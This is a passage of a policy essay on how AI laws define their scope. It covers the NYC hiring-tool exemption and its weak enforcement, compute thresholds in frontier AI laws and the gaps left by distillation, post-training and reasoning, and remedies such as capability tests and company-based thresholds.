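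Lawyers and campaigners also disagree about whether to call the exemption a loophole. The law firm Fisher Phillips uses that word, but says that employers whose managers play the predominant role in decisions can "properly" say that the law doesn't cover them. An employer that actually gives its recruiters more say has done what the city's definition encourages. Bills in the state legislature would close the exemption and give applicants the right to sue, including the right to sue the companies that build and sell the tools.

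### Weak enforcement as another explanation

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits government agencies, reviewed the first two years of the city's enforcement of the law and found it ineffective, according to DLA Piper. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. The department had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

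The problems were in audits by employers that had accepted that the law applied to them, so a wider definition wouldn't have prevented those problems. The Comptroller's staff also tested the city's telephone hotline, and 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. In September 2024 a department spokesperson had said that it had received no complaints about the law, but the hotline test casts doubt on whether that meant all was well.

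These failures make it harder to blame relabelling for the low number of audits. An employer that expects no inspection can ignore the law, so it has little reason to rename or redesign anything. Lawmakers will not learn how many companies use the exemption until someone enforces the rules. The department has promised interviews and tool demonstrations where appropriate.

The New York case also counts against the dilution claim. If narrow coverage led regulators to concentrate on the remaining cases, the city should have examined its audits carefully. The department had only a few dozen to review and still missed most of the problems. Expertise and procedure mattered more than the number of cases, though the department enforces many other laws and may have given this one low priority.

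### Lines drawn by computing power

Frontier laws make it harder for a company to decide for itself that it is exempt, because they rely mainly on numerical thresholds. The table compares the four adopted laws, using the Center for Data Innovation's account of their thresholds.

| Law | Threshold in training calculations | Can a model below it count? | Can a model above it get out? |
|---|---|---|---|
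| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | No | No, but the heaviest duties need over $500 million in revenue |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 | No, since legislators dropped the clause on distilled models | No, since they also dropped the cost floor |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 | No, as in California | No, as in California |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10^25 | Yes, if the Commission designates it | Yes, if the provider shows that it is less capable than the most advanced models |

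The EU threshold is one-tenth of the American one, but it only creates a presumption. A provider can rebut it by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced models. The Commission can also designate a model that used less computing power, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

The three American laws are simpler to apply. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* says computing power is attractive as a legal test because officials can measure and verify it, and developers can estimate it before training begins. But developers can therefore also plan a model just below the threshold. A training run of 9.9 × 10^25 calculations uses 1% less computing power than one of 10^26, and would probably produce a model that is almost as good.

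Leading developers have little reason to avoid the threshold, because they compete by training larger models and the duties it triggers in the United States are light. They would have more reason if legislators attached heavier duties to it, such as licensing. The temptation is also stronger for a company slightly behind the leaders, whose next model might cross the threshold by a small margin.

California already prevents companies from escaping its definition by splitting training between them, because it counts the original run and later fine-tuning together. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 calculations and another adds 2 × 10^25, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the second company appears to become a frontier developer even though neither crossed the 10^26 threshold alone. Under the final version of SB 1047, a fine-tuned version of a covered model counted as a new covered model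 only if the extra training used at least 3 × 10^25 calculations and cost more than $10 million, so a developer could have made many smaller changes without creating a new covered model.

### Capable models below the line

Distillation is harder to deal with. Suppose a developer trains a large model with 3 × 10^26 calculations, then uses its answers to train a smaller one with 5 × 10^24. The smaller model may inherit much of the larger one's ability, but its training used only one-twentieth of the American threshold and half the European one. If the developer keeps the large model for internal use and sells only the small one, it will not have to publish California's transparency report, which is due when a developer releases a frontier model. A large developer would still need a plan for the catastrophic risks of the model it kept.

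The gap is wider when another company distils the model. If a small firm trained its model on answers from a frontier developer's chatbot, it would have no frontier duties in any of the three states. The clause that New York's legislators dropped might have closed this gap.

Developers can also make a model cheaper to run by pruning it (removing parts that contribute little) or quantizing it (storing its numbers less precisely). A court might well treat the result as the same model, but the laws give less guidance about how many such changes would make it a new one.

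Post-training turns a raw model into a useful product, and it can make the model much more capable with a small share of the total calculations. California counts those calculations, but the count doesn't measure how much the model improved. The American laws don't cover a model whose total is still 5 × 10^25 calculations after post-training, however capable it has become.

The threshold counts the computing power used to train a model, but not the computing power the model uses to answer questions. Newer "reasoning" models work through a problem at length before replying. A model that writes 100,000 words of working instead of 1,000 uses at least 100 times as much computing power on that answer and may solve a problem it would otherwise fail. The Center for Data Innovation concludes that two models with identical capabilities may be subject to different rules.

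These are weaknesses in the threshold, but developers who benefit from them aren't always trying to evade it. Distillation makes models cheaper to run, and developers were using it before frontier laws existed. The effect on oversight is the same whatever the motive, but a clause that punishes deliberate avoidance would miss developers who had ordinary commercial reasons.

### How a narrow category becomes broad

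The threshold can also cover too many models. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since revoked, introduced the 10^26 figure when no model on the market had reached it. xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, was the first to do so. Epoch AI projects that roughly 30 notable models will exceed the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to the Center for Data Innovation.

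Growth from 30 to 200 in three years means that the total nearly doubles every year, with an average of about 57 new models a year. If the 40-officer regulator from the earlier example had to spend 400 hours reviewing each one, it would use about 22,700 of its 64,000 hours, or 35%, on models of a kind that was unusual when legislators chose the number. Many of them would no longer be among the most capable. A law written only for frontier models could then weaken oversight of the newest ones, as critics say broad definitions of AI do.

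That outcome would require a legal duty to review each model, which California's law doesn't impose. State officials receive incident reports and can read what developers publish, so the growing list burdens developers more than the state. The projection is more worrying for the EU, where the threshold is lower and the AI Office has to assess a provider's arguments if the provider tries to rebut the presumption.

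A fixed computing threshold can also miss more of the models that worried legislators, even as the number of models above it grows. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third each year, an ability that took 10^26 calculations in 2025 would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in 2027 and 4 × 10^23 in 2030. The rate is illustrative, but with any steady improvement, a dangerous ability would eventually need less computing power than the threshold.

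A legislature has to decide whether it is more concerned with the leading models or with dangerous abilities. If it wants to watch the leading models, because they will probably be the first to develop new dangers, it should raise its compute threshold as training runs grow. If it wants to watch for dangerous abilities, because a model that can help someone make a biological weapon would be as dangerous in 2030 as in 2026, it should lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient. The EU's right of rebuttal follows the first approach, because it compares a model with the most advanced ones. A provider might therefore be able to get a model out of the category because its competitors had improved, even though the model was as dangerous as before.

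*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes the underlying problem as using computing power as a proxy for capability, and capability as a proxy for risk. It recommends that a law leave room for both a definition the legislature writes and a more detailed one an agency can update.

### Remedies and the work they create

| Remedy | What it closes | Compulsory work for officials |
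|---|---|---|
| Clause against avoidance | Known tricks, such as using an affiliate | Little, since officials act on suspicion |
| Regulator updates the number | Gradual drift | A periodic review |
| Capability test | Distillation, post-training and long reasoning | Heavy if officials must test every model |
| Company-based threshold | Splitting or shrinking a model inside a large company | Little |
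| Scope based on a tool's purpose | Renaming and redesign of ordinary tools | Little, unless officials must check each tool |
| Broad scope, heavy duties for a few | Arguments about what counts as AI | Little, if the lowest tier has almost no duties |

Biden's executive order on AI shows how a definition can itself guard against avoidance. Its general definition covered models that a person could easily modify to give them dangerous abilities, even if the developer released them with safeguards. But officials would have had to judge how easy a modification was, and companies could have disputed their judgment. The order also set a much lower threshold, 10^23 calculations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, which might be dangerous despite their small size.

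A general clause, like those in many tax laws, would let the regulator disregard any step a company took mainly to escape the rules. This would create no routine work, but cases would depend on the company's motive and would need the lawyers who also work on frontier investigations. In New York, the clause would achieve little against an employer that gives interviews and software equal weight, because the employer could say it thinks this is the best way to hire.

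Letting a regulator update a threshold is easier than amending a statute. SB 1047 would have had a state agency set its computing thresholds from 2027, and would have kept the original figures if the agency did nothing. But the bill fixed the $100 million cost floor, so the agency could not have changed it. SB 53 requires only an annual reassessment and leaves the decision to legislators, while the European Commission can amend its threshold itself.

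Agencies usually have more technical expertise than legislatures and can act faster, but their rules are easier to challenge in court. This risk has grown for US federal agencies because courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute and expect Congress to clearly authorise rules of major economic or political importance. A statute could avoid most of this risk by stating that the agency may change the number and listing what it must consider.

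A capability test comes closest to what legislators care about. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have CAISI, the US government's testing body, develop a definition based on capabilities relevant to catastrophic risk and update it regularly. This could cover a distilled model that falls below a computing threshold. But it would need the scarcest staff to run and interpret the tests, and a developer can't be certain of the result before training the model.

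Legislators could save officials' time by having developers test their own models and report whether they are covered. New York's experience with employers suggests that relying on this would be risky, because companies would again decide whether the law applied to them. A government could reduce the risk by testing only the models whose reports it has reason to doubt, for example because outside researchers have found unexpected abilities.

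Company-based thresholds avoid some of these arguments about models. In 2025, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed applying frontier rules to developers based on characteristics such as their spending on AI research, rather than on whether a particular model crosses a threshold. A covered company could not escape the rules by distilling, pruning or splitting its models, because the rules would cover all of its work. A regulator could identify these companies from their accounts, and the list would grow more slowly than a list of models if most new models came from the same few developers.

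The heaviest duties in California's SB 53 depend on a developer's revenue, including that of its affiliates, so a company can't escape them by moving its AI work into a small subsidiary. Revenue is a poor measure for a new developer, though. A laboratory that had raised billions from investors but sold nothing yet would avoid these duties, while a test based on spending would cover it.

Any company test can miss a small firm with a dangerous model. A company that distilled a competitor's system, for example, might spend too little to qualify. A law could let the regulator designate individual models, as the EU does, and keep the company test for routine coverage. The regulator would then supervise a short list and could add a model when it saw a reason to, without reviewing every model on the market.

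For ordinary tools, *Null Compliance* proposes defining a law's scope by the tool's purpose. A hiring law would then cover any system that turns applicant information into a simple score or ranking, whatever its method and however the employer describes its role. This would close the 40% exemption in the earlier example and probably cover points-based forms too. The law would become much broader, but employers would do most of the extra work, particularly if they published their audits in a standard format in one public place.

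The city could also require every large employer to state whether it uses such a tool, so that officials could see which employers had broken the rule by not filing. If 1,000 employers filed a statement, and officials checked a random 5% at ten hours each, the checks would take 500 hours a year. An employer that lied for a full year would risk a fine of up to $547,500 at the current maximum of $1,500 a day. With a 5% chance of detection, that maximum would amount to an average penalty of about $27,000. This might persuade some employers to pay for an audit, but not those that fear a discrimination lawsuit costing much more.

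A broad scope with heavy duties for a few companies prevents less relabelling than its supporters suggest, because companies will argue about where the heavy duties begin. New York's law covered a broad list of techniques, but employers avoided the law through its narrower test of how much a tool influences a decision. The EU disputes over which systems are high-risk are similar.

A broad definition does help when it gives officials a power they can use later. A distilled model below the EU's threshold is still a general-purpose AI model if it can do many tasks, so its provider must give the AI Office documentation, and the Commission can designate the model as a systemic risk. In California, a similar model is a "foundation model" whose developer has no duties, and officials would need new legislation to act. This advantage comes from covering all general-purpose models, so the law doesn't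 need to cover spam filters as well.

The Commission can designate a model only if someone notices it. The scientific panel's alerts may help, but the panel and the AI Office's small safety unit must also watch the leading developers. A small firm's capable distilled model could go unnoticed for months, even though the law already covers it.
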